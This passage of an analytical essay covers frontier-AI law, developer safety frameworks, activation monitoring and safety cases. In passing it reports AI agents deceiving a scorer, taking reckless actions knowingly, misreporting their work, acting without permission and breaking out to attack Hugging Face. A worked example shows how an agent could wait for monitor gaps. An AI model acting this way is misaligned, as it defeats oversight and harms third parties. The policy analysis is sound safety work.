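where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/20, the perplexity is 20, and if p is always 1/5, it is 5. More efficient training lowers perplexity, so this measure would register progress that a compute threshold misses. It would still leave out tools and computing in use, which may be why OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests. The proposal doesn't specify the limits.

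### No exemption for a missing planner

None of these legal tests depends on whether a model has a planner or a world model. Two of the EU's criteria, the number of weights and the kinds of input and output, describe the architecture, but neither shows whether the model can plan. The Illinois law covers models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. California and New York take much the same approach. A developer who agreed with LeCun that language models can't plan would have the same duties as one who didn't.

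In the EU, a developer can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. The presumption concerns capabilities, so the lack of a built-in planner would help only as indirect evidence that the model was weak, and strong results on planning tests would outweigh that evidence.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded final passage, defines catastrophic risk by its scale and by causes that are mostly things a model might do. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The cause can be a model's escape from its developer's or user's control, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

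This high bar leaves it unclear whether developers would have to report an event like the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. The agents at OpenAI tried to deceive a scorer in a test of hacking, not deception, but lawyers could disagree about whether the event met the rest of the definition.

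The Illinois audits will examine the developer more than the model. An auditor has to determine whether the company has followed the law, including the framework it published. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary to do this, but doesn't have to test the model independently. A company could therefore pass by faithfully running tests that miss the real danger. Business Standard reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

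### Capability levels at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers' safety policies depend mainly on tests of what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared both called for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities and set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels for three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the Critical level if it could introduce unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

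In 2025 OpenAI listed long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards and sandbagging only as subjects for research, although they are closer to dangerous agency than the risks on its main list. To qualify for the main list, a risk has to be measurable, among other conditions. That makes the policy easier to apply, but it can exclude a serious danger because nobody has a good test for it.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and in September it confirmed that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level. The level determined the model's safeguards, which included restrictions on its hacking abilities, but didn't prevent its release. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework as its models approach or cross the thresholds.

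Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, relies on published reports about the risks of the company's models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

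Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show how much judgment these policies require. CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns new ones. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that it hadn't reached CB-2. It said the CB-2 judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Two assessors could agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether the model had reached CB-2.

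### The part inside inspection plays

Anthropic inspected Mythos 5's activations before release to help assess how the model tends to behave. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and its activations indicated that it was aware that it was doing something it shouldn't. This is useful to know because a model that knowingly breaks a rule needs different training, whereas clearer instructions may help if it misunderstood the rule. Anthropic still treated behavior as the primary evidence. It used the activations to interpret that behavior and to check how much the model's awareness of being tested had affected the results.

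OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can act on behavioral evidence alone, without knowing what goal a model has or whether it has one. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It had also become more likely to continue tasks without asking for permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

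Inspecting a model's internals has a more regular role in monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that check a model's activations at every token it writes. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The classifiers can be useful even if they make many mistakes, because a flag only prompts an investigation.

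No rule described here requires a developer to inspect activations. The EU's reference to "appropriate technical tools" is broad enough to allow it, and an Illinois auditor might ask for the results, but behavioral tests alone could satisfy both the EU rule and the auditor. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire to study models during training is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it finds.

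### Safety cases

Capability thresholds become less useful once a model has clearly crossed them, because the question is then whether people can use it safely. Developers have begun to answer that question with safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

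Suppose a developer wants to show that an agent in training won't break into another company's network. The objective might be to keep the chance of a break-in below 1 in 1,000 per attempt, and the scope would be this model in this computing environment. The simplest argument is that the model lacks the skill, with hacking tests it failed as evidence. Nobody could make that argument for OpenAI's strongest models after July 2026.

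The developer might argue instead that several safeguards would all have to fail. If 1 attempt in 200 gets out of the closed environment and the monitor misses 1 in 10 of those, only 1 in 2,000 would escape unnoticed, which meets the objective. But multiplying the two figures assumes the failures are independent. If an agent can find out when the monitor isn't working and waits until then, the true figure could be close to 1 in 200. An assessor therefore needs evidence of how the agent would behave if it noticed the weakness, which the test results for each safeguard don't provide.

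In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The proposal covers training but not later use, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

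Much of the evidence OpenAI asks for concerns the training process. Staff and AI agents would review the training tasks for flaws that might reward cheating, as one software task at OpenAI had done. Developers would track how often a model recognizes tests, and decide how often is enough to block progress. They would also keep the model's written reasoning away from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that scores well. Other evidence would come from repeated attempts to break out of the closed environment and from tests of the monitors.

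卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review that would follow. Someone from another team would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team would have to reply. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, could veto the run. After a serious incident, researchers would run experiments on the training process to find the cause. Such experiments would address why the agents in the Hugging Face attack had come to behave as they did, which the records of the attack left open.

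thezvi considers the proposal a great improvement but doubts that even full compliance would make a sufficient case for a much more advanced system. One suggestion is to treat an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. A blocked attempt does no damage, but it is evidence about what the model would do if the safeguard failed.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to release. Apollo Research's planned assessment at OpenAI suggests what claims a safety case might involve. Besides the claims about training and detectable reasoning, thezvi lists the claims that strong tests don't bring out subversion and that models haven't attempted it in internal use. Training records, tests and monitoring can support all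 four claims, and inspecting activations could strengthen the claim that the reasoning would be detectable.

### The cost of each kind of mistake

How strong this evidence has to be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let C be the cost of restricting a harmless system, D the cost of releasing a dangerous one, and p the probability that the system is dangerous. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and releasing it has an expected cost of pD, so restriction is the better choice when

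p > C / (C + D).

If a needless delay would cost $100 million and a dangerous release would cause $1 billion in damage, the developer should hold the system back when p, the probability that it is dangerous, is above about 9%. If the damage would be $10 billion, the threshold falls to about 1%. In that case, someone who is 95% sure, based on a system's design, that it is harmless should still restrict it.

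The recent pauses give some idea of C. OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after an agent in training reached the internet in September. That summer, it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, as it announced in August. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security standards caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Users also lose the benefits a harmless system would have provided in the meantime.

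Developers can usually reverse these restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. It built new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A developer can also make C smaller by restricting only the dangerous uses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The harm from a dangerous release is often harder to undo. Hugging Face can replace stolen credentials but can't retrieve every copy of its private code, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them.

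The formula treats all costs alike, whoever bears them, but a developer pays for most of a delay itself, while outsiders suffer much of the damage from an attack. If the developer expected to pay only a tenth of the $10 billion, its own break-even point would rise from about 1% to 9%. Competition raises it further when a delay means losing customers to a company that didn't stop. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the state's attorney general alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control," could lower the break-even point by shifting more of the cost of damage onto the company. Shared limits could also lower it by reducing what a developer loses to its rivals when it waits.
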